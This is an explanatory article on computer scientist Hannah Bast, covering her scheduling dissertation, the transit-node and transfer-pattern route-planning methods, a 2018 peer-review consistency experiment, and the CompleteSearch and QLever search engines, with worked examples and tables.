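# Hannah Bast: career, research and appointment to the Bundestag's commission on artificial intelligence

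## From Saarbrücken to the Freiburg chair

Hannah Bast is a German computer scientist who has held the chair of algorithms and data structures at the University of Freiburg since 2009. She works mainly on finding routes through road and public-transport networks and on searching very large collections of text and facts. In 2018 she joined the Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body in which outside experts and members of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, study a subject and make recommendations. She was one of 19 experts, according to the University of Freiburg's *Freiburg computer scientist advises German parliament* (2018).

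Bast's appointment to a commission on AI needs some explaining, because she is known for algorithms that people design and write out step by step. In its press release *Auftrieb für Künstliche Intelligenz* (January 2019), the University of Freiburg attributed most of the recent progress in AI to machine learning, in which a program draws general rules from data. The university still listed "algorithms and data structures" among the AI subjects covered by seven of its professorships, alongside robotics and computer vision. But a university announcing new AI posts has reason to define AI broadly, and Bast's own work, which began with parallel computing, is a better guide to what she could tell a parliament.

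### Studies and doctorate

Bast studied computer science and mathematics at Saarland University in Saarbrücken from 1988 to 1994. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she received intermediate degrees in both subjects in 1990 and a diploma in computer science, equivalent to a master's degree, in November 1994. Torben Hagerup advised her diploma thesis, "Fast Parallel Space Allocation, Estimation and Integer Sorting", on algorithms for computers with many processors working at once. The bibliography dblp, in *Hannah Bast*, lists a 1991 conference paper with Hagerup on parallel hashing, a way of storing items so that a program can go straight to each one, and a follow-up in 1992. A journal article with the same title as the thesis came out in 1995.

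She did her doctorate under Kurt Mehlhorn and passed the oral examination on 4 February 2000, summa cum laude. Her papers from those years list the address of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, also in Saarbrücken. In June 2000 the Max Planck Society gave her its Otto Hahn Medal for 1999. The society awards the medal to up to 30 young researchers a year for work connected with their dissertations (Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, *Ausgezeichnet!*, 2026). In 2001 Saarland University gave her its dissertation prize, the Dr. Eduard Martin Preis.

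### The dissertation: handing out work of unknown length

Bast's dissertation, *Provably optimal scheduling of similar tasks* (2000), starts from a problem in high-performance computing. Programs spend most of their running time in loops, and in many scientific programs the passes through a loop can run in any order, so several processors can share them. Nobody knows beforehand how long each pass, or task, will take. Whenever a processor falls idle, it takes a chunk of the remaining tasks. Each chunk adds some overhead because the processors have to coordinate, fetch data and calculate how much to take. The program can continue only when the last processor has finished. Large chunks therefore risk leaving most processors idle while one finishes a slow chunk, but small chunks increase the total overhead.

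Suppose, for example, that two processors share 16 tasks and each chunk adds one second of overhead. The first six tasks take six seconds each and the other ten take two seconds each, but the scheduler does not have these times in advance. The tasks total 56 seconds of work, so the processors need at least 28 seconds even without overhead.

| Strategy | Chunk sizes | Total overhead (s) | Total idle time (s) | Finish (s) |
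|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal chunks | 8, 8 | 2 | 24 | 41 |
| One task at a time | sixteen chunks of 1 | 16 | 0 | 36 |
| Shrinking chunks | 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 2 | 33 |

With two equal chunks, one processor gets all the slow tasks and works until second 41, while the other stops at second 17. Taking single tasks balances the load perfectly but wastes eight seconds per processor on overhead. The shrinking chunks start large, while there is still time to even out the load, and end small. Fixed chunks of two or three tasks would also have finished at 33 seconds here, and chunks of four at 34, but the best fixed size depends on the unknown task times.

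By the late 1990s, programmers had invented many shrinking-chunk schemes but had no proof of how well even the simplest ones performed. The usual mathematical approach treats task times as random draws from a known distribution. Bast objected in *On Scheduling Parallel Tasks at Twilight* (2000), a long journal article on the same problem, that this assumes too much knowledge. Someone may know that a task takes between 10 and 20 milliseconds without knowing the average, but choosing a probability distribution commits them to one.

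Instead of the distribution, she gave the scheduler an estimated range of processing times, from α(*w*) to β(*w*), for every chunk size *w*. She also used a number ε, known only when all the work is over, to measure how far, on average, the actual chunk times fell outside their ranges. A late chunk weighs more in ε than an early one, because every other processor may have to wait for it.

The quantity to keep small is the wasted time, which is all overhead and idle time divided by the number of processors. In the example it comes to 13, 8 and 5 seconds, and adding the unavoidable 28 gives the finishing times in the table. For *n* tasks, *p* processors and an overhead of *h* per chunk, Bast proved that the least wasted time any scheduler can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

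(*h* + ε) · γ\*(*n*/*p*).

The function γ\* counts rounds. In each round, every processor gets one chunk, and γ maps the number of unassigned tasks per processor before the round to the number after it. In the example this number falls from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0, so there are four rounds. Less certain estimates require smaller chunks and therefore more rounds. Bast gave an algorithm that achieves the bound, and she also proved that no other algorithm can do significantly better, which justifies the word "optimal" in the title.

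How much this matters depends on the number of tasks. Suppose chunk times can range from half to twice their expected length, with 1,000 tasks per processor and *h* + ε equal to one. Ignoring constant factors, the minimum wasted time is then about 10 (the base-two logarithm of 1,000), compared with about 32 (the square root) for the best fixed chunk size and about 1,000 for both naive strategies from the table. When the task times are independent random draws, the minimum grows even more slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm.

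Bast drew practical advice from the theory. A scheduler that underestimates the irregularity of its tasks can perform disastrously, while one that overestimates it loses little, so when in doubt, it is better to make chunks too small than too large. Chunks should also stop shrinking at a size a few times the overhead, a rule programmers had followed for years without a theoretical reason. For moderate irregularity, very simple schemes were good enough, and some of the elaborate ones in the literature gained nothing from their complexity.

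The theorem leaves constant factors open, so it is more useful for ruling out a bad strategy than for choosing between two good ones. Bast answered that such factors matter little here. If the wasted time is 1% of the total work, the program finishes within a factor of 1.01 of the ideal, and if it is 5%, within a factor of 1.05.

### Saarbrücken, Google and Freiburg

From 2000 to 2007 Bast was a researcher at the Max Planck Institute, where she led a group on information retrieval (the study of search) and applied algorithmics. Her subjects changed quickly. The last scheduling paper that dblp lists for her is from 2002. In 2003 she published with Mehlhorn and Guido Schäfer on speeding up Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, and from 2005 most of her papers were about search. In 2006 she published the first papers on transit nodes for road routing and on the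 search technique behind her CompleteSearch engine, the two lines of work she became known for.

In 2008 and 2009 Bast led a research group in Saarbrücken's Cluster of Excellence, a large publicly funded research programme. She was also a visiting scientist at Google in Zürich from April 2008 to July 2009. Her CV shows the two posts overlapping, but the university magazine uni'wissen (2014) describes two years at the cluster followed by a year and a half at Google. That cannot be right, because the two periods would run from 2008 into 2011, and she took up the Freiburg chair in 2009. At Google she developed a method for planning public transport journeys that Google Maps later adopted.

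Bast turned down a full professorship at the University of Mainz in June 2008. Asked whether choosing Freiburg had been a decision against Google, she told uni'wissen that in a way it was: "no private company can offer me the freedom I enjoy at the university."

### Applied algorithmics

Bast calls her field applied algorithmics. On the chair's home page, the University of Freiburg's *Professor Hannah Bast*, her group explains the term as taking real problems that need efficient algorithms, solving them in theory, and then also writing software that works in practice. The group says this software should follow established standards, and it commits to testing, documenting and maintaining it. In the group's view, most academic software is written to support a single publication, is barely tested and soon falls out of use, because universities reward researchers above all for the number of their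 papers. The group gives no figures for this, and the comparison flatters its own work. Still, others can use it to judge that work by checking whether the programs run at full scale for people outside the group.

The dissertation meets only half of this definition. It addressed a real problem and gave usable advice, but its main result was a theorem. The later work produced working systems, which are based on a different trade-off from the one between overhead and idle time.

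A system that answers questions can do part of its work once, before any question arrives, which is called precomputation. Query time is how long the system then takes to answer a single question. More precomputation usually shortens query time but requires more storage and preparation time.

In a road network with a million junctions, a program that prepares nothing in advance has to search outward from the starting point for every question, and on a long journey it may explore most of the network. A program could instead calculate the distance between every pair of junctions once and look up the answers. But that table would have a trillion entries, which would fill four terabytes at four bytes each, and one closed bridge could make many of them wrong. Useful designs compromise by storing a well-chosen fraction of the answers and assembling the rest on demand.

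Search works the same way. A program looking for a word has to read every document unless it has already prepared an index, a stored and ordered arrangement of the data that leads directly to a list of the documents containing the word. An index that also covers pairs of words would answer some questions faster still, but would take up more space and take longer to build. A fast query time therefore means little without knowing how long the preparation took, how much it stored, and what happens when the data change.

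### Offices and teaching in Freiburg

Bast was dean of studies at Freiburg's Faculty of Engineering from 2012 to 2018 and became dean of the faculty on 1 October 2018. She was the first woman to hold the office in the faculty's 23 years, according to the University of Freiburg's *New Dean Prof. Dr. Hannah Bast* (2018). The faculty then had about 1,800 students, 50 professors and more than 450 research staff.

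Bast was dean for one year, although her CV still lists the deanship as running "since 2018". Rolf Backofen, a bioinformatician, succeeded her on 10 October 2019, according to the University of Freiburg's *New Dean* (2019). Her predecessor and Backofen each served two years. The university gave no reason for her shorter term when it announced the change. She was a member of the Enquete Commission throughout her year as dean.

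Bast has won teaching prizes at both universities. Saarland's computer science department gave her a Teaching Innovation Award in 2007 for a lecture course on suffix arrays, a data structure for searching text. Freiburg gave her its University Teaching Award in 2013 for a concept called "Learning by Programming". According to the University of Freiburg's *Ehre für gute Lehre* (2013), she wrote programs live in the lecture, under the same conditions the students faced in their exercises. Students submitted their code through a purpose-built system that tested it automatically, and they could ask questions in an online forum and watch recordings of the lectures. The reasoning, as in applied algorithmics, is that a running program shows that a student understands an idea and can implement it.

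Bast wrote on an older staff page, *Hannah Bast*, that she recorded all her lectures, with sound, video and slides. The chair's public course list at the University of Freiburg goes back to the winter of 2010 and includes student evaluations for many courses. The chair regularly teaches information retrieval, algorithms and data structures, programming in C++ and, more recently, databases. Machine learning rarely appears in the course titles. The clearest example before her appointment to the commission is a seminar in the winter of 2017/18, "Deep Natural Language Processing", on handling human language with neural networks.

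### The 2018 peer-review experiment

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where a programme committee decides which submissions to accept. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, had two committees judge the same 166 papers independently. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only 43%. In 2018 Bast, as programme chair for the applied track of the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA), repeated the test with fewer papers and more detailed records.

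*ESA 2018* (ALGO 2018, 2018) shows that the organisers announced the experiment in advance and promised to publish the comparison. Two 12-member committees each reviewed all 51 submissions. Bast matched the committees for seniority, gender, continent and research topic, and gave them identical written instructions. Reviewers first scored papers from −2 to +2 without seeing each other's opinions, then discussed each paper, and finally compared the undecided papers and voted. They wrote 313 reviews in all. Bast asked them to update their scores whenever they changed their minds so she could measure the effect of each stage.

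Each committee accepted 11 papers. The conference took every paper that at least one committee accepted, 15 in total, so the committees had seven in common. Bast (2019) reports this as a 64% overlap in *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment*, her slides on the results. Her later blog post, *PART 1* in Communications of the ACM, gives 58% because it uses a different cutoff. In the slides, 58% is the overlap when each committee accepts its top 12 papers, which is closer to the 24% acceptance rate they were aiming for. Committees choosing papers at random would have had an overlap of 22% to 24%.

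The committees agreed most about weak papers. One rejected 20 submissions as clearly inadequate and the other rejected 17, and neither considered accepting any paper that the other had put in this group. They agreed much less about strong papers. Nine papers received only top scores from one committee, but the other committee rejected four of them and gave only two of them all top scores.

Bast compared the two committees' rankings of the papers with some chance of acceptance, on a scale where 0% is the similarity expected by chance and 100% is identical order. The similarity was 46% after the first reviews and rose significantly, in the statistical sense, to 63% after the discussion of individual papers. It was 58% after the final comparisons and votes, so this last stage, on which committees can spend a lot of time, had no measurable benefit.

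These numbers are so small that one more paper in common would have raised the overlap from 64% to 73%. They also do not show that ESA's reviewing was better than that of NIPS. By a rough binomial calculation, two committees choosing 12 papers each would share seven or more about one time in five even if the true rate of agreement were 43%. Bast thought that her result was probably an upper limit for computer science conferences. ESA has a fairly close-knit community, and she had chased reviewers for replies in a way that chairs seldom do.

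The experiment also measured only consistency. Two committees can agree because they share a prejudice, and the data do not show whether the accepted papers were better than the rejected ones. The results do undermine the belief in a natural line between papers that deserve acceptance and papers that do not, at least above the clear rejects. Bast proposed that conferences drop the late discussions, accept more papers, and decide the middle group by a lottery in which a higher score gives a better chance. Her own evidence supports the weighting, since the rankings agreed well enough to show that the scores carry real information.

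Bast has since co-chaired a larger conference, SIGIR 2026, with Marc Najork and Min Zhang. The conference took place in Melbourne in July 2026. In the call for short papers, Maistro (2026) described SIGIR as the main international forum for research on information retrieval.

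## Route planning on roads and public transport

A route planner represents a road map as a network of junctions joined by road segments, each with a travel time. The shortest-path problem is to find the route between two junctions with the smallest total travel time ("shortest" usually means quickest). The standard solution, Dijkstra's algorithm, keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, with the best travel time from the start found so far for each. At every step it removes the junction with the smallest time, whose time is then final, and checks whether the roads leaving it give a quicker route to any neighbouring junction. It stops when it removes the destination.

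Dijkstra's algorithm always finds the best route, but it must first process every junction that is closer to the start than the destination is. For a trip from Freiburg to Hamburg, it would also search Switzerland and much of France. The usual test case was the US road network, with about 24 million junctions and 58 million segments. *TRANSIT*, by Bast, Funke and Matijevic (2006), gives the average query time on this network as "on the order of seconds", and *Robust, Almost Constant Time Shortest-Path Queries in Road Networks*, by Sanders and Schultes, gives it as about ten seconds. Commercial route planners therefore kept to major roads once they were far from both ends of the trip, which was fast but could miss the best route.

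### Transit nodes

Bast and her two colleagues in Saarbrücken started from the observation that people driving from a big city to somewhere far away leave the city by one of a few roads, wherever they live in it and wherever they are going. In the paper's example of a city centre, 14 points covered every long trip. The researchers called such points transit nodes. The few transit nodes that matter for a particular place are its access nodes.

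To find the transit nodes, the program lays a square grid over the map. Around each cell it draws two larger squares, five and nine cells wide, and works out the quickest routes from the cell to the edge of the outer square. The junctions where these routes cross the edge of the inner square become the cell's access nodes, and the access nodes of all cells together are the transit nodes. The program then stores the travel times from each junction to its access nodes and between every pair of transit nodes.

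If two places are more than four cells apart, the quickest route between them has to pass through an access node of each. A query then needs no search at all. The program adds up three stored times for every combination of access nodes and takes the smallest sum. Suppose the start has access nodes A and B, and the destination has X and Y, with these invented times in minutes:

| Combination | Start to access node | Between access nodes | Access node to destination | Total |
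|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, X | 12 | 180 | 7 | 199 |
| A, Y | 12 | 168 | 15 | 195 |
| B, X | 9 | 186 | 7 | 202 |
| B, Y | 9 | 175 | 15 | 199 |

The best route takes 195 minutes and goes through A and Y, although B is closer to the start and X is closer to the destination. With about ten access nodes at each end, a real query needs about a hundred sums, whether the trip is 300 or 3,000 kilometres long.

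The sums give only the travel time. To list the roads, the program finds which neighbouring junction lies on a route with exactly the right remaining time, moves to it, and repeats this until it reaches the destination.

### The test on the US road network

The size of the grid is a compromise. Bast, Funke and colleagues, in *In Transit to Constant Time Shortest-Path Queries in Road Networks*, a joint paper with Peter Sanders and Dominik Schultes of Karlsruhe from 2007, measured its effect on the US network:

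| Grid | Transit nodes | Table entries per junction | Queries far enough apart | Hours to find the transit nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 2,042 | 0.1 | 91.7% | 8.3 |
| 128 × 128 | 7,426 | 1.1 | 97.4% | 8.8 |
| 256 × 256 | 24,899 | 12.8 | 99.2% | 10.6 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 351,484 | 2,545.5 | 99.9% | 16.1 |

The finest grid would need a table of about 60 billion travel times. Bast and her co-authors combined the 128 and 256 grids, using the finer one only for pairs of places too close together for the coarser one. They therefore had to store only about one in 200 of the finer grid's table entries. Precomputation took 20 hours and produced 21 bytes of data per junction, about half a gigabyte in all. For 99% of queries, the query time was 12 microseconds, about a hundredth of the best figure published before. Listing every road on the route raised the average to about 5 milliseconds.

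The remaining 1% were short trips, for which the program fell back on a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that ignores minor roads where it safely can and jumps along stretches without turnings. These queries took about 5 milliseconds each and accounted for four-fifths of the overall average of 63 microseconds. The test drew both ends of each trip at random from the whole country, so nearly every trip was long. People ask for shorter trips, and according to the paper, local queries may dominate in some applications.

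Sanders and Schultes handled short trips better. They had already been working on a similar idea, but with about five times as many access nodes per junction. In their paper, they credit Bast's group with introducing transit nodes, and according to Bast and colleagues, this formulation prompted the two to develop their own idea further. They used their own highway hierarchies, a computed ranking of roads by their importance for long trips, to choose transit nodes, and added more layers of transit nodes for shorter trips. Their fastest version averaged 4.9 microseconds per query on the US network, and the slowest kind of query took about 20. Its precomputation took under three and a half hours, but it stored 244 bytes per junction, more than ten times as much as the grid.

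The two groups also published a one-page article in Science, *Fast routing in road networks with transit nodes* (Bast, Funke and colleagues, 2007). German newspapers, radio and television covered it, according to a co-author's list, *Press coverage of our article*.

The joint paper states that the biggest obstacle to using the method might be that it was "far too fast for classical route planning". Earlier methods already needed only about a millisecond, roughly as long as it takes to read out the route once found. The gain matters more in traffic simulation and logistics, where a program may need millions of travel times but hardly any routes.

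### Rival methods for roads

In 2015 Bast and seven other researchers, several of whom had invented competing methods, compared route-planning methods in a long survey. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) concluded that there was still no best method for roads, because each makes a different trade-off.

Contraction hierarchies are the most widely reused alternative in the survey. The precomputation removes junctions one at a time, from the least to the most important, and adds a shortcut wherever a removal would break a quickest route. A query then searches from both ends, moving only towards more important junctions. Queries take about a hundred times as long as with transit nodes, but the precomputation is simple and quick. *Transit Node Routing Reconsidered* (Arz, Luxen and Sanders, 2013) combines the two methods by using contraction hierarchies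 to choose the transit nodes, which cuts the precomputation time by a factor of ten.

In hub labelling, every junction stores a list of important junctions, or hubs, with the travel times to them. The lists of any two junctions share a hub on the quickest route between them. Unlike transit-node routing, the method uses no central table, and a query takes about as long as five accesses to main memory. It was the fastest method known at the time of the survey, though it needs much more space than its competitors.

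Customizable route planning answers queries more slowly but adapts more easily to changes in travel times. It separates the precomputation that depends only on the road layout from the part that depends on travel times, so a traffic jam requires repeating only the second part. For a navigation service with live traffic, this can matter more than saving a few microseconds per query.

The survey also reports that other researchers had found a flaw in an optimised routine for the grid method's precomputation, which could lead to routes that were not the quickest. A slower version of the precomputation is correct and gives the same query times.

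### Why timetables are harder

Planning a route on public transport differs from planning one on roads because a bus connection exists only when a bus leaves, while a road segment takes about the same time whenever someone drives along it. Bast's lecture course *Efficient Route Planning* (2012) described two ways of turning a timetable into a network. In the first, each connection has a travel time that depends on the time of day. In the second, every arrival or departure is a separate point, such as "Freiburg main station at 10:57", and waiting on the platform is a link from one point to the next. The second kind of network is much larger, but ordinary road algorithms find correct routes on it.

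Route-planning methods designed for roads do not run much faster than Dijkstra's algorithm on public transport timetables. Arc flags, a method that marks each link with the regions it leads to, makes road queries more than 5,000 times faster but timetable queries only three or four times faster.

Public transport has less of a hierarchy than the road network, as Geisberger (2011) argued in his doctoral thesis, which Bast examined. A driver far from both ends of a trip can ignore side streets, but a passenger on a medium-length trip may do better with a chain of regional trains than with an express, and no general rule determines which is better.

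Another reason is what Bast calls the "15 hours to the next village" problem. By car the next village is always a few minutes away. By bus it may be 15 hours away if the last one has just left. A program that explores a station's surroundings cannot stop until it has reached that village, and by then it has searched everything within 15 hours' travel, which may be most of the country. Transit nodes depend on cheap local searches of exactly this kind. (Their name has nothing to do with "transit" in the American sense of public transport.)

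Passengers care about more than arrival time. A three-hour journey without a change and a two-hour journey with two changes can both be good answers, so the program has to find both. It also has to allow time for changing vehicles, but not for passengers who stay on the same vehicle.

### Transfer patterns

The solution Bast developed with Google engineers relies on changes between vehicles, which road journeys do not have. Even very long journeys involve few changes, and the good journeys between any two stations use the same few places to change all day. A transfer pattern is the list of stations where a passenger gets on, changes and gets off. Bast and six co-authors published the method in 2010 as *Fast Routing in Very Large Public Transportation Networks Using Transfer Patterns*.

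The precomputation finds the best journeys between each pair of stations at all times of day and keeps only their patterns. It also builds a table for each line, listing its stops, the minutes between them and its departure times from the terminus. A query fetches the patterns for the two stations, joins them into a tiny network and runs Dijkstra's algorithm on it. Every link in this network is a direct ride, which the program looks up in the line tables.

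A passenger at stop A wants to leave for B at 10:20. The two patterns are A–C–B, by tram and then bus, and A–B, by an occasional direct bus. The tram times come from Bast's *Efficient Route Planning* lecture of July 2012, and the rest are invented. The tram reaches A seven minutes after leaving its terminus and C after 21 minutes, so the passenger can catch any tram that leaves the terminus at 10:13 or later. The first leaves at 10:15 and stops at A at 10:22 and at C at 10:36. Buses from C to B leave at 10:37 and 10:52 and take 12 minutes. Changing takes three minutes, so the passenger misses the first bus and arrives on the second at 11:04. The direct bus leaves A at 10:45 and arrives at 11:10. The program offers both journeys, because one arrives earlier and the other has no change. For a passenger starting at 10:40, the direct bus would arrive earlier as well as having no change, since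 the next tram does not leave its terminus until 11:20. In both cases the program uses the same two patterns and does not have to look at any other line.

The average query took a few milliseconds on networks with up to half a billion links. The method also handled walks between stations, timetables that vary by day, and trips that start at an address.

The drawback is the precomputation, which, done naively, requires a search of the entire network from every station. In the same lecture, Bast estimated that this would take about 80 hours of computing for 10,000 stations and about 1,000 years for a million. She and her colleagues therefore selected about 1% of stations as important, mostly places where many journeys change, and ran the full search only from those. For every other station, they stored patterns only as far as the next important one. The 15-hour problem arose again here, so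 they limited it by ignoring local journeys that needed more than two changes to reach an important station. Bast told her students that such journeys are very rare in practice, but ignoring them meant that the method, unlike transit node routing, could miss a best journey.

Delays can also cause the program to miss the best journey. A late tram is easy to enter in the line table, and the program then uses the new times. But if the delay makes it quicker to change at a fourth station, D, which was never on a best journey in the printed timetable, the program cannot find that journey because no stored pattern contains D. Repeating the precomputation for every late tram is impractical.

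### Cheaper precomputation

Google continued to support the work with a Focused Research Award for Bast's group in Freiburg and the groups of Peter Sanders and Dorothea Wagner in Karlsruhe. Arno Eigenwillig, a Google engineer and co-author of the 2010 paper, described the results after three years and singled out two of them in *An Update on fast Transit Routing with Transfer Patterns* (2016).

*Scalable Transfer Patterns* (Bast, Hertel and Storandt, 2016) removes repetition from the stored patterns. Nearly every good journey from Paris to Cologne uses the same few long-distance trains, whichever local stops it begins and ends at, but the original method stored the whole pattern again for each pair of stops. The newer method divides the network into clusters with many connections inside and few to the outside. It computes patterns within each cluster, and then between the stops on the clusters'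 borders, which in Germany make up only 10,886 of 251,763 stops. A query joins local and long-distance patterns. From their experiments, the researchers estimated that the patterns for the whole world would fit into 30 gigabytes, a thousandth of what the original method would need, and that the computing time would fall by a similar factor.

The second result removes repetition over time. If a bus runs every ten minutes, most of its departures lead to the same journeys, so the program can treat them as a group while still handling the exceptions exactly. Bast and Sabine Storandt estimated that this alone made the search for patterns 60 times faster than the original set-up. The worldwide figures are extrapolations, and Eigenwillig was reporting on work that his employer had paid for and that built on his own research. The saving in space is still plausible, because so few stops lie on a border.

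Other researchers avoided heavy precomputation. RAPTOR and Trip-Based Routing scan compact timetable arrays instead of building a network. After light precomputation, Trip-Based Routing answers queries in under a tenth of a second, even on large networks. It is slower than transfer patterns but much easier to update when the timetable changes. A later technique that draws on both transfer patterns and hub labelling finds the best journeys for a whole day in under half a millisecond, but it requires up to ten times the precomputation.

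### What Google Maps adopted

Google has confirmed that it used transfer patterns. Eigenwillig wrote that transit directions in Google Maps became so much faster in 2010 that the result could update while the user dragged the ends of the route across the map. He attributed this to transfer patterns, which he said Bast and a number of Google engineers in Zürich had created. In July 2012 Bast still told her students it was the algorithm "at work behind Google Maps". By 2016 the transit directions covered more than 20,000 cities and towns in over 70 countries.

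An undated University of Freiburg page, *Prof. Hannah Bast*, states in the present tense that transit routing on Google Maps "works with our algorithms". The evidence from Google covers only public transport, not driving directions, so it does not show that Google used transit nodes. Eigenwillig presented the two later improvements as research and did not say that Google had built them into Maps. His post is ten years old, and Google may have changed or replaced the method since.

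### Maps and station data

Bast's group also works on displaying transport networks. Its Travic website shows public transport moving on a map in real time, with worldwide coverage according to the university. The group's publication list, the University of Freiburg's *Publikationen*, includes a series of papers from 2018 about drawing transit maps automatically. One difficulty is ordering the lines that share a stretch of track so that they cross as little as possible. For the New York subway, Bast, Patrick Brosi and Storandt reduced the mathematical constraints in this problem from 229,000 to about 3,700, which allowed a computer to solve it in less than a second.

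This work uses machine learning to prepare the data, not to find the routes. Before a program can combine two timetables, it has to identify "St Pancras International" and "London St Pancras" as the same station. In 2020 Bast, Brosi and Markus Näther trained a classifier to do this using pairs of station names and their positions. It scored over 99% on a measure that counts both missed and false matches, compared with at most 94% for the best hand-designed measure and 75% for distance alone.

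## Search engines and knowledge-graph queries

While Bast was working on transit nodes in Saarbrücken, she was also building a search engine, CompleteSearch, with Ingmar Weber. Their paper *Type less, find more* (2006) introduced its index. After every keystroke, CompleteSearch lists possible completions of the last word and the best documents for those completions. Google Suggest, which appeared while they were developing CompleteSearch, completed queries from a list of popular ones. CompleteSearch instead took its suggestions from the documents, offering only words that occur together with what the user has already typed.

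In *The CompleteSearch Engine* (2007), Bast and Weber give the example of someone searching Wikipedia who has typed "ontol sem". The engine suggests "semantic" and "semiotics". It does not suggest "semiconductor", one of the most frequent words in Wikipedia beginning with "sem", because that word has little to do with ontologies.

### Completing a half-typed word

Text search usually uses an inverted index, which lists the numbers of the documents containing each word in ascending order. To find documents with both "ontology" and "semantic", the program reads the two lists side by side and keeps the numbers that appear in both. A half-typed word takes much more work, because "sem" can become thousands of words, and the program would have to fetch, merge and sort all their lists before the user presses the next key.

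Bast and Weber instead stored words that are close together in the alphabet in one block, sorted by document number. In this invented example, the block covers the words beginning with "sem", and the program already knows from earlier keystrokes which documents contain a word beginning with "ontol":

| Document | Words in the block | Contains "ontol…" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | semiconductor | no |
| 3 | semantic | yes |
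| 4 | semiconductor | no |
| 5 | semantic, semiotics | yes |
| 7 | semiconductor | no |
| 8 | semiconductor | no |
| 11 | semantic | yes |
| 12 | semiotics | yes |

A single pass through the block, without sorting, finds three documents for "semantic", two for "semiotics" and none for "semiconductor", although that word is the most frequent of the three. With one word per block, the structure would be an inverted index again, and one block for all words would amount to a copy of the documents. The best block size lies in between, and most queries then need only one block.

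Bast and Weber proved that the blocks compress at least as well as the lists of an inverted index. They also measured both on three collections:

| Collection | Index | Size | Average query time (s) | 99% of queries within (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeopathy forum, 450 MB | inverted | 70 MB | 0.033 | 0.384 |
| | blocks | 62 MB | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| Wikipedia, 7.4 GB | inverted | 2.2 GB | 0.171 | 2.272 |
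| | blocks | 2.0 GB | 0.055 | 0.492 |
| Terabyte, 426 GB | inverted | 4.6 GB | 0.581 | 16.83 |
| | blocks | 4.9 GB | 0.106 | 0.865 |

They described the blocks as faster by an order of magnitude, which holds for average query times only on the smallest collection. On Wikipedia, queries were three times as fast on average. But the slowest queries matter more for an engine that has to answer after every keystroke, and on the largest collection the blocks cut these from 17 seconds to less than one.

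### From words to facts

CompleteSearch could also answer some questions by adding artificial words. Wherever a Wikipedia article mentioned Tony Blair, for example, the program added the word "politician:tony blair". A user could then type "audience pope politician:" and the completions would be politicians who had met the pope. To find which of them were German chancellors, the program ran a second query, "german chancellor politician:", and kept the names that appeared in both lists. This worked even if no single page contained both pieces of information. Bast and Weber wrote that they were surprised their index could do this.

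A knowledge graph makes such combinations easier because it stores facts directly, each as a subject, a predicate and an object. SPARQL, the standard language for querying knowledge graphs, dates from 2008, according to Ali, Saleem and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of RDF Stores & SPARQL Engines for Querying Knowledge Graphs*. Here are five facts, adapted from an example by Bast, Kalmbach and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient SPARQL Autocompletion via SPARQL*:

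| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Meryl Streep | gender | Female |
| Meryl Streep | award won | Oscar Best Actress |
| Oscar Best Actress | is a | Oscar |
| Ang Lee | award won | Oscar Best Director |
| Oscar Best Director | is a | Oscar |

This query asks for women who have won an Oscar. Words with a question mark are variables, which the database has to fill in:

```
SELECT ?person ?award WHERE {
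  ?person <gender> <Female> .
  ?person <award won> ?award .
  ?award <is a> <Oscar> .
}
```

Only Meryl Streep matches the first line. The second line matches two pairs, Streep with Best Actress and Lee with Best Director. Since ?person must be the same in both lines, only Streep's pair remains. Her award also satisfies the third line, so the result is a one-row table containing "Meryl Streep" and "Oscar Best Actress". The query excludes Lee because the graph doesn't list him as female, so it would also exclude a woman whose gender was missing from the graph.

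### How QLever works

QLever, the open-source database that Bast's group began in Freiburg, answers such queries on graphs with billions of facts. Before answering queries, it gives every name a number, in alphabetical order. For example, if "award won" is 1, Meryl Streep is 5 and Oscar Best Actress is 7, the fact that Streep won the award becomes 5, 1, 7. At eight bytes per number, a fact takes up 24 bytes before compression. QLever processes queries using only these numbers, then turns the result back into names.

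QLever then stores the full list of facts in up to six sort orders. Sorting by predicate, object and subject puts all women together, ordered by their own numbers. Sorting by predicate, subject and object puts all awards together, ordered by winner. To combine the first two lines of the query, QLever reads the two lists in parallel, always moving forward in the one with the smaller number, and records each match. This operation, called a join, reads each list only once, even with millions of entries.

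The order of the joins matters. Starting with the first two lines produces a table of every woman who has won any award, sorted by person, which QLever has to sort again by award before it can use the third line. Starting with the Oscars keeps the table small. A query planner estimates how much work each order would take and picks the one that takes the least. QLever also caches recent results, including those of intermediate steps, and the planner counts these as requiring no work. This helps people who build a query line by line.

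The 2021 version of QLever computed every intermediate table in full, whereas some rivals can stop as soon as they have the few rows a user wants. It also could not change individual facts, so an update to Wikidata meant rebuilding the index, which took almost a day. Later versions accept updates.

Bast and Björn Buchhold designed QLever to search both facts and text, as indicated by the title of their 2017 paper, "QLever: A Query Engine for Efficient SPARQL+Text Search". A query can combine a condition on the facts with one on the text, for example to find all politicians mentioned in a passage together with the words "audience" and "pope". The index has to record which people and things each passage mentions, much as CompleteSearch did with its artificial words.

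### Suggestions for people writing SPARQL

The Oscar query is harder to write for Wikidata, the free knowledge graph run by the Wikimedia movement, than the example suggests. The user has to know that Meryl Streep is Q873, that "award received" is P166, and that P1686 links an award to the film she won it for. To help with this, Bast and her co-authors added autocompletion. At each point in the query, it suggests names and predicates that would still lead to a result, with the most frequent first. The program generates a SPARQL query in the background to produce each list of suggestions.

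Some of these background queries take a lot of computation. Once a user has typed that ?x is a person, for example, the database has to count how many people have each predicate, such as gender or birth date. One test graph has 4 million people with 37 million facts between them. Many of these people have the same set of predicates, so there are only 115,000 different sets. QLever records each person's set during precomputation. It then counts how many people have each set and adds that number to the count for every predicate in the set. This cut the query time from 6.6 seconds to under 0.1.

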